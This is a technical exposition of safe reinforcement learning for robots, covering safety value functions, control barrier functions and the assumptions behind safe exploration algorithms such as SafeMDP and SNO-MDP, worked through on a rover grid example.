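A state is viable exactly when V(s) ≥ 0. *CrossSafe* (2026), on safety filters for robots, uses this equation with the threshold set to zero. The equation is also very close to the recursion Hans and colleagues proposed in 2008 for learning a backup policy, except that they attached the margin to transitions instead of states.

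To compute V, one can start with V = g − h and apply the equation until the values stop changing. In cell 5, the agent keeps a margin of 0.6 by staying, and it can't do better because the present margin counts too. The same reasoning gives 0.6 in cell 7 and 0.9 in P. Cell 6 gets −0.3 because leaving it doesn't undo the violation. Here V equals g − h everywhere because the agent can always stay.

Now suppose loose sand carries the rover out of the pit and into cell 6, whatever action it takes. Then V(P) = min{ 0.9, −0.3 } = −0.3. The pit still meets the threshold by a wide margin, but the rover can't avoid a violation on the next step.

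| State | g − h | Safe route from cell 2 | Viable | Returnable | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | yes | yes | yes | 0.6 |
| 6 | −0.3 | no | no | no | −0.3 |
| 7 | 0.6 | no | yes | no | 0.6 |
| P | 0.9 | yes | yes | no | 0.9 |
| P, if the agent can't stay | 0.9 | yes | no | no | −0.3 |

A reward-seeking agent can take any action that leads to a state with V ≥ 0, even if the policy that maximises V would not take it. In the original example, these actions include the move into the pit, so an exploring agent also needs the return condition.

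When there are several safety requirements, a single recursion has to include all of them. For example, a rover on a plateau whose charger lies across a steep slope can stay off the slope forever by not moving, or keep its battery charged forever by driving across, but it can't do both. Safety values computed separately for the two requirements would both be positive, but a single V computed from the smaller of the two margins would be negative.

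If something besides the agent, such as wind, also affects the motion, the analysis can treat it as an opponent. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this version as a zero-sum game. The agent picks the action with the best worst-case outcome. If a gust could push the rover one cell to the right after each move, staying in cell 5 would be unsafe, but steering left would keep it in cell 4 or 5. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, caution that planning for the worst disturbance can make the agent too conservative.

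### Learning the safety value

In continuous time, V solves a partial differential equation of the Hamilton–Jacobi type, so researchers call this analysis Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The traditional method solves the equation on a grid. According to Ganai and colleagues, engineers have used it only on systems with at most six state dimensions, because the amount of computation grows exponentially with the dimension. With 100 grid points per dimension, a six-dimensional grid has 10¹² points.

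Reinforcement learning can approximate V from samples, but the equation causes a difficulty. Ordinary value learning works because its update is a contraction, which means that it brings any two guesses closer together by a fixed factor. The solution is then unique, and the updates approach it from any starting point. The safety equation lacks this property. In the original pit, where the agent can stay, it reads

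V(P) = min{ 0.9, max( V(P), −0.3 ) },

and every number from −0.3 to 0.9 solves it. The true safety value is the largest solution. A learner that starts with the guess V(P) = −0.3 would never correct it, and would reject the pit as unsafe.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, restored the contraction by adding a discount factor. In the present notation their equation is

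V(s) = (1 − γ)(g(s) − h) + γ min{ g(s) − h, max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues. For the original pit, the only solution is now the correct value, 0.9. Fisac and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, and checked its results against analytic and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

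Discounting gives distant danger less weight, so an unsafe state can appear safe. In the pit with loose sand, the discounted value is 0.9 − 1.2γ. This is −0.18 for γ = 0.9 but 0.06 for γ = 0.7, so an agent using the smaller γ would consider the pit viable. If the sand took n steps to carry the rover into cell 6, with a margin of 0.9 until then, the value would be 0.9 − 1.2γⁿ. Even with γ = 0.99, this is wrongly positive for n ≥ 29. The remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training, but this weakens the contraction.

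In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use one parameter to set the average lookahead, which is 100 steps in their main setting, and another to maintain the contraction. Their learner looks ahead a random number of steps, takes the worst margin it observes, and only sometimes includes its current estimate for the final state. On tasks with a humanoid robot, they report more accurate safe-set boundaries and margins than with one-step updates. But the learned value is specific to a given policy, so a negative value means that this policy will fail, though another might not. The test labels are also based on the assumption that a robot stays safe if it ends an episode in a safe state, which they say may not hold.

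Another option is a discount that can't change the sign. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply the future margin itself by a discount. For the safety problem in discrete time this gives

V(s) = min{ g(s) − h, γ max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

The pit with loose sand now has the value −0.3γ, which is negative for every γ. The operator is still a contraction, but over an infinite horizon every viable state gets the value 0, because discounting shrinks a positive margin toward 0 the further in the future it occurs. The value therefore separates viable from non-viable states but doesn't give the margin of the viable ones.

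*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value function for returnability, the "safe-arrival value". It gives a reward of 1 when the agent first reaches a base set by a safe route, discounted by the time this takes. With cell 2 as the base set and a discount of 0.9, cell 5 has a value of 0.9³ = 0.729, while cell 7 and P have a value of 0. The discount doesn't change which states count as returnable here, because any state with a safe way back has a positive value, however long the route.

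### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a function B on the states that tells a controller how quickly it may approach the edge of a safe set. Aaron Ames and colleagues brought the idea into wide use in control engineering. The safe set consists of the states with B(s) ≥ 0, and all of them must meet the threshold g(s) ≥ h. In discrete time, every state in the set must have an action that satisfies

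B(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η) B(s_t), with η between 0 and 1.

An agent that always takes such an action keeps B(s_t) at or above (1 − η)^t B(s_0), so it never leaves the set. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) states the condition with the opposite sign and uses h for the barrier function, not a threshold.

The parameter η limits how much of the margin the agent may use up in one step. With η = 1, the next state only has to be in the set, while with η = 0 the margin may never fall. In the running example, g − h is a valid barrier function because the agent can always stay where it is. Moving from cell 4 to cell 5 halves the margin from 1.2 to 0.6, so it requires η of at least 0.5. With a smaller η, the agent can't reach cell 5 and its best value drops from 39.2 to 10, although every state on the way is safe. The condition also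 lets the agent enter the pit if η is at least 0.44, because a barrier function guarantees viability but not return.

In the pit with loose sand, g − h is no longer a barrier function. The margin at P is 0.9, but the only action leads to a state with margin −0.3, which violates the barrier condition for every η. A barrier function must guarantee that a suitable action exists, in addition to rating the present state as a safety function does.

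It is easy to confuse the two when the controller can't change the relevant quantity immediately. Kushwaha and Biron use the example of a cart that balances a pole while moving along a track. To keep the cart on the track, they take p² − p_max² as the barrier function, where p is the cart's position and p_max the distance from the centre to the end of the track. But a force on the cart changes its acceleration, not its present speed. If the cart is near the end and moving outwards fast enough, no force can satisfy the condition. Suppose the track ends 2 m from the centre, the cart is at 1.5 m, and it can brake at 2 m/s². At 1 m/s it needs 0.25 m to stop, and at 2 m/s it needs 1 m, which is more than the 0.5 m left. Leaving the pole aside, a suitable barrier function for outward motion at speed v and braking rate b is

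B = p_max − p − v²/(2b),

the distance that would remain after full braking.

The safety value V is also a barrier function. Its recursion ensures that V(s) is never greater than the value of the best next state, so some action always keeps V from falling, and the barrier condition holds for every η. El-Hajj and colleagues credit Choi and colleagues with connecting the two approaches in continuous time through a "control barrier-value function".

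The most common use of barrier functions in reinforcement learning is as a filter, which replaces the learned policy's proposed action with the nearest action that satisfies the barrier condition. In the example with loose sand, a filter based on V would block the move from cell 3 into the pit. A filter based on g − h with η = 1 would allow that move and then have no acceptable action at P. Kushwaha and Biron list such deadlocks among the main open problems. Many designers add a slack variable, which permits a violation at a penalty so that the filter always returns an action, but this removes the strict guarantee.

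The filter also needs to predict the effect of each action, usually from a model of the system. Errors in a learned model can invalidate the barrier function, as can errors in a neural network that represents the barrier function itself. As Chen and colleagues point out, training usually enforces the barrier condition only at sampled states, so guaranteeing it for the states in between requires separate verification.

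## What changes when the reward, the safety function or both are unknown?

An agent that knows both r and g only has to plan. If it has to learn either function by moving around, it will act on wrong estimates along the way. A wrong estimate of the reward usually does much less harm than a wrong estimate of safety.

### The four cases

| Reward | Safety function | What the agent must learn | Errors it can recover from |
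|---|---|---|---|
| known | known | nothing | none arise from learning |
| unknown | known | r inside the safe region | wrong estimates of r, if it can get back |
| known | unknown | g, where it could open a way to known reward | estimates of g that are too low |
| unknown | unknown | both | wrong estimates of r, if it can get back, and estimates of g that are too low |

When both the reward and the safety function are known, the designer can remove the forbidden states, and the agent then plans in an ordinary MDP. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts with a value of 0 everywhere and repeatedly sets each state's value to its reward plus γ times the highest value among the permitted next states. In the running example, only cell 6 is forbidden. The values converge to 50 in cell 5, 46 in cell 4, 42.4 in cell 3 and 39.2 in cell 2. After 44 rounds, the value of cell 5 is within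 1% of its final value.

When only the reward is unknown, the agent can run an ordinary learning algorithm inside a fixed region of permitted states. A wrong estimate then only reduces the reward it collects, provided that it can return to where it was. If it enters the pit because it overestimates the reward there, it can't safely get back out. The agent therefore needs either a region within which it can always return (here cells 1 to 5) or episodes that restart it in cell 2.

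**When only the safety function is unknown**, the agent can use the known rewards to decide which parts of g to learn. In the example, only cells 5 and 7 have rewards above 1, so the agent has no reason to find out whether cell 1 is safe. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) studies a task of this kind, in which the agent knows the goal and the penalty for each move and looks for the safe path with the smallest total penalty. The paper's algorithm, GoOSE, investigates the safety of other states only as far as this helps it reach the goal.

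When both the reward and the safety function are unknown, the agent can't tell in advance which states are worth proving safe. Wachi and Sui's SNO-MDP algorithm works in two stages. The agent first expands the region it can prove safe, recording rewards on the way, and then maximises reward inside that region. In the second stage it can ignore any remaining uncertainty about g, so only the reward is unknown. However, the agent may spend a long time proving that low-reward states are safe.

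### Known and unknown transitions

In any of these cases, the transitions may be known or unknown. Wachi and Sui give the example of a drone learning to hover. Its designer may know which states are unsafe, such as those with a pitch angle above 50 degrees, without knowing exactly how the drone responds to its controls. The designer of a planetary rover is mainly uncertain about the terrain.

An agent that knows g exactly can still violate the constraint if it doesn't know the transitions. For example, if it doesn't know where the pit's exit leads, it may climb down, take the exit and end up in cell 6.

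Turchetta and colleagues avoided this problem in their Mars experiment with SafeMDP. Their transition model treats the ground as flat, so every move succeeds, and only the heights, which determine g, are uncertain. The model is wrong about moves that are too steep, but this doesn't matter as long as the rover attempts only safe moves.

| Algorithm | Reward | Safety function | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
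| SafeMDP | not used | unknown | known, deterministic |
| GoOSE (path task) | known | unknown | known, deterministic |
| SNO-MDP | unknown | unknown | known, deterministic |
| SABRE | observed while acting | unknown | unknown, random |

LoBiSaRL, Wachi and colleagues' algorithm for binary feedback, also allows unknown random transitions. Its guarantee covers whole episodes, so the agent has to consider how each action affects its later safety.

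### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

If the agent overestimates a reward, a visit corrects the error. Suppose it starts in cell 2 and wrongly estimates the reward in cell 1 at 9 per step. It moves there, observes a reward of 1 and turns back. The detour reduces its value from 39.2 to 33.6. An underestimate can last forever. If the agent estimates the reward in cell 5 at less than 1, it never goes there to correct the error, and its value is 10.

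Many learning algorithms are therefore optimistic about reward. In its second stage, SNO-MDP plans with

μ_r(s) + √α · σ_r(s),

where μ_r(s) is the estimated reward, σ_r(s) is the uncertainty of the estimate and α sets the degree of optimism. Visits reduce the uncertainty, so the bonus shrinks in states that the agent already knows well.

An overestimate of safety may be impossible to correct. If the agent wrongly classifies cell 6 as safe, it drops through the pit and into cell 6 on its way to cell 7. If this wrecks the rover, the agent has collected a total reward of 2.7 and can't use what it has learned. If it instead underestimates g in cell 5, it misses the higher reward for a while, but more readings from cell 4 may correct the error.

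The agent should therefore enter a state only if the state is safe even at the lower confidence bound. That rule doesn't tell it where to explore, so SafeMDP and SNO-MDP use the upper bound to decide. Suppose the agent knows that g changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a slightly looser bound than the 0.9 used earlier. Its readings so far show that g in cell 4 is between 0.7 and 1.7. If g in cell 4 is at the lower bound of 0.7, g in cell 5 could be as low as −0.3, so the agent stays out. If g in cell 4 is at the upper bound of 1.7, g in cell 5 is at least 0.7, so it is worth measuring cell 4 again. If further readings narrow the range to between 1.1 and 1.3, then g in cell 5 is at least 0.1, and the agent may enter.

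GoOSE also uses the upper bound to choose its destination. It picks the best target among the states it might still prove safe, then takes measurements in safe states until it proves the target safe or rules it out. On real Mars terrain, Turchetta and colleagues found that GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path to the goal. Since SafeMDP ignores goals and explores everything, much of this reduction probably comes from not exploring states irrelevant to the goal.

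Wachi and Sui's optimistic set excludes any state that the agent couldn't prove safe even if g were at its upper bound in the states it can visit. They describe the excluded states as unsafe with high probability, but their definition doesn't imply this. If the agent knows that g is exactly 0.6 in cell 5, then g in cell 6 could be anything from −0.4 to 1.6. The optimistic set excludes cell 6 because the lowest possible value is negative, even though the cell may be safe.

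### What the agent can observe

In SafeMDP, the agent receives a noisy reading of g in the state it visits. Wachi and Sui's synthetic experiment also lets the agent observe g in neighbouring states, which makes the problem much easier. In the running example, an agent with accurate readings would see from cell 4 that cell 5 is safe and from cell 5 that cell 6 isn't, so it could map cells 1 to 5 without knowing how fast g can change. Success with this kind of feedback is therefore weaker evidence that a method would work on a rover that can measure only the ground beneath it.

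At the other extreme, the agent may have only an alarm that sounds when g falls below h. If it never crosses the threshold, it never hears the alarm and learns nothing about its margin. Silence in a state s means only that g(s) ≥ h. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance, then for a state s' at distance d the agent can conclude only that

g(s') ≥ h − L·d,

which is below h for every positive d. Silence therefore can't prove any new state safe, however long it lasts. In the running example, an agent that demands proof would stay in cell 2 forever.

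Knowing the shape of the safe region helps only partly. If the agent knows that all safe states lie on one side of a straight boundary and the alarm stays silent at two points, it can infer that everything between them is safe, but not that anything beyond them is. An imprecise alarm could be more useful. If it sometimes sounded when g(s) was just above h, the agent could learn something about how far g(s) is above h from how often it sounded.

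The agent learns more if it also has examples of unsafe actions, but numerical safety readings are still better than labels. Bennett and colleagues illustrate this with a safety function that is linear in a one-dimensional state. The agent can locate the boundary quite precisely from noisy numerical readings, but even perfectly accurate labels don't let it classify any state between the last known safe one and the first known unsafe one.

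The SABRE algorithm gets examples of unsafe actions without taking them, because between episodes the agent can ask an oracle whether any action is safe in a state it has already seen. In the running example, it could learn that moving right from cell 5 is unsafe without making that move. SABRE also needs a policy known to be safe, such as not moving, and a set of candidate safety functions that includes the true one. It rewards the agent for reaching states where the candidates that fit the labels so far differ on whether an action is safe. The agent reaches those states using only policies that all these candidates classify as safe.

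Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small simulated task with five steps per episode. It took no unsafe actions in 7,000 episodes and learned a near-optimal policy, while requesting labels for only about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. SABRE depends on an oracle that can judge an action without seeing its outcome, which may be realistic for a cleaning robot near a staircase but less so for a rover on unfamiliar ground.

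### Which policy counts as the best?

A claim that an algorithm is near-optimal depends on the policy used for comparison. In the running example there are at least three candidates.

| States open to the comparison policy | Best reward per step | Value from cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 9 | 62.5 |
| All states on safe routes, with g known | 5 | 39.2 |
| States certifiable to accuracy 0.3 | 1 | 10 |

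The last row uses the certifiable region, the largest set the agent can be sure of proving safe from its starting states at a given accuracy. An accuracy of 0.3 means the confidence interval for g is 0.3 wide, so the lower bound can be up to 0.3 below the true value. In cell 4 the true value is 1.2, so the lower bound could be as low as 0.9. If g changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, that bound guarantees only that g is at least −0.1 in cell 5. The certifiable region is therefore cells 1 to 4, where every reward is 1.

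An agent that stays in cell 2 forever is optimal by this standard, although its value is only about a quarter of what it could safely obtain. The standard is also sensitive to small changes in the accuracy and in the bound on how fast g changes. At an accuracy of 0.2, the region includes cell 5, and the best reward per step rises from 1 to 5. If the agent averages independent readings, it needs about 2.25 times as many for this accuracy as for 0.3. With the tighter bound of 0.9, cell 5 would just qualify even at an accuracy of 0.3. With a bound of 1.3, it wouldn't qualify at any accuracy.

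The theorems for GoOSE and SNO-MDP compare each algorithm with the best option in the certifiable region. For GoOSE, Turchetta and colleagues call the shortfall "ε-safe regret". Wachi and Sui define their optimal value over the same region but then describe SNO-MDP as close to the optimal policy in the "original safety-constrained MDP". Their proof shows only that SNO-MDP is close to optimal within the certifiable region, and in the example the optimal values for the region and the original MDP differ by 29.2. Their experiments use a stricter standard, comparing SNO-MDP with an agent that knows the reward and safety functions from the start.

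Turchetta and colleagues describe the certifiable region as the largest set of states that any algorithm could classify as safe without visiting unsafe ones. This is true only for the feedback and prior knowledge that they assume. An agent that can observe neighbouring states or consult an oracle may be able to classify more states as safe.

Because SABRE has an oracle, Bennett and colleagues can compare it with the best policy that is actually safe, which corresponds to the second row. They show that

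loss against the best safe policy ≤ loss against the best policy already proven safe + n·p,

where n is the number of steps in an episode and rewards are between 0 and 1. Here p is the highest probability with which any safe policy would reach a state where the safety of some action is still uncertain. SABRE chooses its exploration to reduce p, so states that no safe policy ever reaches don't matter.

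It is therefore worth checking the comparison policy before relying on a near-optimality result. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists both SNO-MDP and Sauté RL as having optimality guarantees, but doesn't give their comparison policies. Sauté RL is compared with the best policy that stays within the budget, whereas SNO-MDP is compared only with the best policy that stays in states the agent can prove safe.

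## What must be assumed before an unknown safety function can be learned safely?

If g can take any value in an unvisited state, data from other states can't show that the state is safe. Suppose the agent in the running example knows g exactly everywhere except in cell 3. Compare the true safety function with a second one that equals −5 in cell 3 and agrees with the first everywhere else. Both functions produce the same measurements until the agent enters cell 3, so any learning rule is equally likely to enter it under either function. A rule that must be safe with probability 1 − δ for every possible safety function can therefore enter cell 3 with probability at most δ. The same holds for every unvisited state, so the agent can do little except stay where it is.

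Turchetta and colleagues give a discontinuous safety function as an example of a hopeless case. But in a finite MDP, assuming continuity alone doesn't help, because every function on a finite set of states has some largest rate of change, including the one that drops to −5 in cell 3. To rule that function out, the designer has to specify numerical bounds, such as a limit on the rate of change.

| Assumption | What the designer supplies | What it rules out |
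|---|---|---|
| Safe seed | states S₀ with g ≥ h | a start in unknown territory |
| Lipschitz continuity | a constant L and a distance d | changes of more than L per unit of distance |
| Bounded RKHS norm | a kernel k and a bound B | functions too irregular for the kernel |
| Linearity in known features | the features and a bound on their weights | every shape that the features can't form |

### The safe seed

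The impossibility argument also applies to the first state. As Wachi and Sui note, an agent that knows no safe states has no viable action at the start. The designer must therefore provide a safe seed S₀, such as a landing site that is known to be flat or controller settings that have already worked.

The value of g in the seed must also be far enough above h. If the agent starts in cell 5, where g is only 0.6, and assumes that g changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, then g could be as low as −0.4 in cell 4, so the agent can never prove that cell 4 is safe, even though g is actually 1.2 there.

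### Lipschitz continuity and the certifiable region

A function g is L-Lipschitz if

|g(s) − g(s')| ≤ L · d(s, s') for all states s and s'.

It follows that g(s) ≥ g(s') − L·d(s, s'), so a measurement in s' gives a lower bound for every other state. At accuracy ε, where the agent's lower bound for g(s') may be up to ε too low, it can be sure of certifying s if some known state s' satisfies

g(s') − ε − L · d(s, s') ≥ h.

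In the running example, the largest change per unit of distance is 0.9, so L = 1 is valid. The table shows the lower bound that each cell provides for the cell to its right.

| Known cell | g | Bound for the next cell, ε = 0 | Bound for the next cell, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | −0.4 | (not reached) |

With ε = 0 the agent can get as far as cell 5, and with ε = 0.3 as far as cell 4. Cell 1 qualifies in both cases. The pit P also meets this condition, because it is one unit from cell 3, but it does not meet the return condition.

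The certifiable region combines this step with the movement restrictions. Let R_ε^safe(S) be the set S together with every state that the Lipschitz step certifies from S. One round of expansion is then

R_ε(S) = R_ε^safe(S) ∩ R^reach(S) ∩ R̄^ret( R_ε^safe(S), S ),

where R^reach is the reach operator from earlier and R̄^ret is the return operator with any number of steps. Repeating the round from S₀ until nothing changes gives R̄_ε(S₀). In the example, R̄_0(S₀) is cells 1 to 5 and R̄_0.3(S₀) is cells 1 to 4.

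Turchetta and colleagues define this region with a strict inequality (> h), but their algorithm uses ≥ h. The difference matters only when a bound equals the threshold exactly, as in the example with L = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, where the algorithm's version includes cell 5 and the definition doesn't.

### Gaussian processes

The Lipschitz step uses one neighbour at a time and doesn't account for noise. A Gaussian process (GP) combines all readings to give an estimate with an uncertainty for every state. A GP is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of states are jointly normal. Its kernel k(s, s') is the covariance between the values in s and s', which determines how much a reading in one state tells us about the value in another.

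Suppose the agent has readings y_1, …, y_t with noise variance σ_n². In the formulas that Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, use for a GP with prior mean zero, the updated mean and variance are

μ_t(s) = k_t(s)ᵀ (K_t + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y_{1:t},

σ_t²(s) = k(s, s) − k_t(s)ᵀ (K_t + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k_t(s).

Here K_t contains the covariances between the measured states, and k_t(s) those between s and the measured states.

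For the running example, take the RBF kernel, also called the squared exponential kernel, with variance 1 and length-scale 2:

k(s, s') = exp( −d² / (2 · 2²) ) = exp( −d²/8 ).

Let the noise variance be 0.01 and the first reading be 1.9 in cell 2. With one reading, the matrices are single numbers. Cell 3 is one unit away, so k = exp(−1/8) = 0.882. The mean at cell 3 is 0.882 × 1.9 / 1.01 = 1.66, and the variance is 1 − 0.882²/1.01 = 0.229, which gives σ = 0.48. If the agent subtracts √2·σ from the mean, the lower bound is 0.98.

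| Cell | Distance | True g | Mean | σ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.88 | 0.10 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.66 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.14 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.95 | −0.73 |

One reading certifies cells 3 and 4, whereas the Lipschitz step from cell 2 with L = 1 certifies only cell 3. A second reading of 1.6 in cell 3 raises the lower bound from 0.01 to 0.57 in cell 4 and from −0.73 to −0.43 in cell 5.

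Turchetta and colleagues' rover experiment uses an interval that extends √2·σ on either side of the mean. If g were a random draw from this GP, the interval would contain the true value in a given state 84% of the time, and the true value would be below the lower bound 8% of the time.

### The RKHS norm

The ground on Mars is fixed and unknown, and only the measurement noise is random. A guarantee for a fixed g therefore needs the assumption that g isn't too irregular for the kernel, rather than the assumption that g is a random draw.

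The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of a kernel is the set of weighted sums of kernel functions centred on different states, together with the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm ‖g‖ measures how irregular a function g is relative to the kernel. On a finite set of states with an invertible kernel matrix K, ‖g‖² = gᵀK⁻¹g, where the vector g lists the function's values. Every function on those states has a finite norm, so assuming a bounded norm rules out functions only if the designer knows a specific bound B.

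In the running example, the values 0.6, −0.3 and 0.6 in cells 5 to 7 alone require a norm of at least 5.5 with the kernel above. Cells 3 to 5, where g falls more steadily, require only 1.7. Most of the irregularity therefore comes from the sharp dip around the unsafe cell.

A bound on the norm also limits the rate of change. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, give the inequality

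|g(s) − g(s')| ≤ ‖g‖ · √( k(s, s) + k(s', s') − 2k(s, s') ).

For neighbouring cells in the example, the square root is 0.48. With a norm of 5.5, the bound lets neighbours differ by 2.7, three times the largest actual difference. A designer who relied on this bound alone couldn't certify any neighbour of cell 2. SafeMDP and SNO-MDP therefore also assume a Lipschitz constant.

The norm assumption differs from the assumption that g is a draw from the GP, though the two are easily confused. Srinivas and colleagues point out that such draws almost surely have an infinite RKHS norm, because they are rougher than the functions in the space. On a finite grid, a draw has a finite norm, but its expected squared norm equals the number of states, so it grows as the designer refines the grid.

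### How wide the intervals have to be

A norm bound leads to intervals of the form μ_t(s) plus or minus a multiple of σ_t(s). The multiplier has to be large enough for the intervals to hold in all states at all times. It therefore depends on how much the agent could learn from its readings, measured as information gain. For readings in a set of states A, this is

½ ln det( I + K_A / σ_n² ).

In the example, the first reading in cell 2 yields 2.31 nats of information. A second reading would add only 0.34 in the same cell, compared with 1.59 in cell 3 or 2.25 in cell 5. The maximum information gain γ_t is the most that any t readings could yield. It grows slowly for smooth kernels because new readings soon become predictable from earlier ones. In d dimensions, Srinivas and colleagues bound its growth by (log t)^(d+1) for the RBF kernel, and by a power of t with exponent below 1 for the rougher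 Matérn kernels.

Papers on safe exploration call the confidence parameter β_t, but some multiply σ by β_t and others by √β_t. The table gives the full multiplier, where δ is the permitted failure probability and R is the noise level.

| Source | Norm assumption | Multiplier of σ |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues, Turchetta and colleagues | ‖g‖² ≤ B | √( 2B + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ) ) |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | ‖g‖ ≤ B | B + R √( 2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ) |
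| Wachi and Sui | ‖g‖² ≤ B | √( B + R √( 2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ) ) |

Turchetta and colleagues reproduced the 2009 formula correctly. Wachi and Sui cite Chowdhury and Gopalan's Theorem 2 for their Lemma 1, but the lemma multiplies σ by the square root of β_t, while the theorem multiplies it by β_t itself. The lemma also uses B to bound the squared norm rather than the norm, as the theorem does.

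With the tightest possible B, the theorem gives a multiplier of N + x and the lemma gives √(N² + x), where N is the norm of g and x is the noise term. The lemma's multiplier is smaller whenever 2N + x > 1. If N = 2 and x = 5, the theorem gives 7 and the lemma gives 3. If x is only 0.5, they give 2.5 and about 2.1. The lemma therefore doesn't follow from the theorem it cites, and SNO-MDP's safety guarantee depends on the lemma. Using Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier would repair this step, but the agent would need more readings. Wachi and Sui's pseudocode also omits the root that their text applies to the reward bonus.

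The formulas differ enormously in practice. Take δ = 0.01, noise of size 0.1 and B just large enough for a norm of 5.5. At t = 1 the formula of 2009 gives a multiplier of about 260. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend newer bounds that replace γ_t with the information in the readings actually taken. For GP noise variance λ below 1, such a bound is

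B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ),

which is about 9.3 after one reading. The rover experiment used 1.4.

With a multiplier of 9.3, the GP alone can't certify cell 3. Even unlimited readings in cell 2 leave σ at 0.47 in cell 3, so the interval extends at least 2.6 below a mean of about 1.7. However, the uncertainty in cell 2 shrinks quickly. After two readings of 1.9, the lower bound there is 1.23, and the Lipschitz step with L = 1 then certifies cell 3 with a margin of 0.23. A larger B would only require more readings. The theorems for SafeMDP and SNO-MDP likewise use the GP to get bounds in known states and L to extend them to new ones. For the rover, Turchetta and colleagues instead used the GP intervals directly in new states.

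### Linearity in known features

A stronger assumption is that g(s) = θᵀφ(s), where the designer knows the features φ(s) and the agent must learn only the weights θ. With n features, n suitable readings determine g in every state, including distant ones. This is the GP model with a linear kernel, and the norm bound becomes a bound on the size of θ. According to Chowdhury and Gopalan, the maximum information gain then grows only as n ln t. Some of the results for unknown random transitions also depend on linearity.

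The agent still needs a bound on the weights to start. In the running example, suppose g is a straight line along the row. A reading in cell 2 gives the height of the line there but not its slope, so without a limit on the slope, the agent can't tell whether cell 3 is safe.

Srinivas and colleagues consider linearity in a fixed set of features often too strict in practice and Lipschitz continuity too coarse. The row of cells shows the danger of relying on fixed features. A straight line through the values of cells 2 and 3 predicts g = 0.7 in cell 6, and a parabola through cells 2 to 4 predicts 0.1, so both would certify cell 6 as safe, although it is the one unsafe cell. A cubic through cells 2 to 5 happens to predict the correct value of −0.3 there, but it predicts −1.6 in cell 7, where the true value is 0.6.

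### What happens when an assumption is false

Assuming too small an L endangers the agent, while assuming too large an L reduces its reward. The table shows both effects in the running example when readings are exact.

| Assumed L | States the agent admits | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | cells 1 to 6 and P | enters the unsafe cell 6 |
| 1 | cells 1 to 5 | best safe value, 39.2 |
| 1.5 | cells 1 to 4 | value 10 |
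| 2 | cell 2 | value 10 |

With L = 0.5, the agent certifies cell 6 as soon as it measures cell 3, because 1.6 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.1. It also admits the pit, since the exit through cell 6 now looks like a safe way back. With L = 1.5, it never certifies cell 5, because the bound from cell 4 is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3.

A cautious L is restrictive partly because the agent's steps are large. Suppose the agent could stop halfway between cells 4 and 5, where g is 0.9. With L = 1.5, a reading at cell 4 would certify the halfway point with a bound of 0.45, and a reading at the halfway point would certify cell 5 with a bound of 0.15. To move this way, the agent would have to take more readings.

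**A wrong kernel** can be just as dangerous. A GP prediction depends on distance divided by length-scale. If the designer chooses a length-scale of 4 instead of 2, the earlier table's lower bound of 0.01 for cell 4 applies to cell 6, which is twice as far from cell 2. With an interval of √2·σ, a single reading in cell 2 would then be enough to certify cell 6, which is unsafe. Later readings may not correct the error, because SafeMDP and SNO-MDP intersect each new interval with the earlier ones, so certified states stay certified. If the intersection is empty, at least one interval is wrong.

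The bound B also has to change with the kernel. The dip in cells 5 to 7 requires a norm of 1.8 with a length-scale of 1, 5.5 with 2, and 20.8 with 4. Even a length-scale of 2 is a poor fit, because if g were drawn from that GP, values as unlikely as these would occur about once in a million draws. Fiedler and colleagues add that on a continuous domain, the function may not belong to the RKHS if the length-scale is wrong, even when the type of kernel is right.

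### Do designers ever know L and B?

Most of this criticism comes from research on SafeOpt, the algorithm that SafeMDP extends to MDPs. SafeOpt tries to find the best settings for a machine, such as the parameters of a controller, without testing any whose performance is below a threshold. It relies on the same kinds of assumptions as SafeMDP, but it can jump directly to any setting it considers safe.

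Fiedler and colleagues argue that a bound on the RKHS norm is very hard to derive from what engineers usually know. To their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the interval multiplier required by the proof with a convenient constant, typically 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the guarantee. They list SafeMDP among the users of 2, but the SafeMDP paper uses the square root of 2, which makes its intervals narrower than a multiplier of 2 would.

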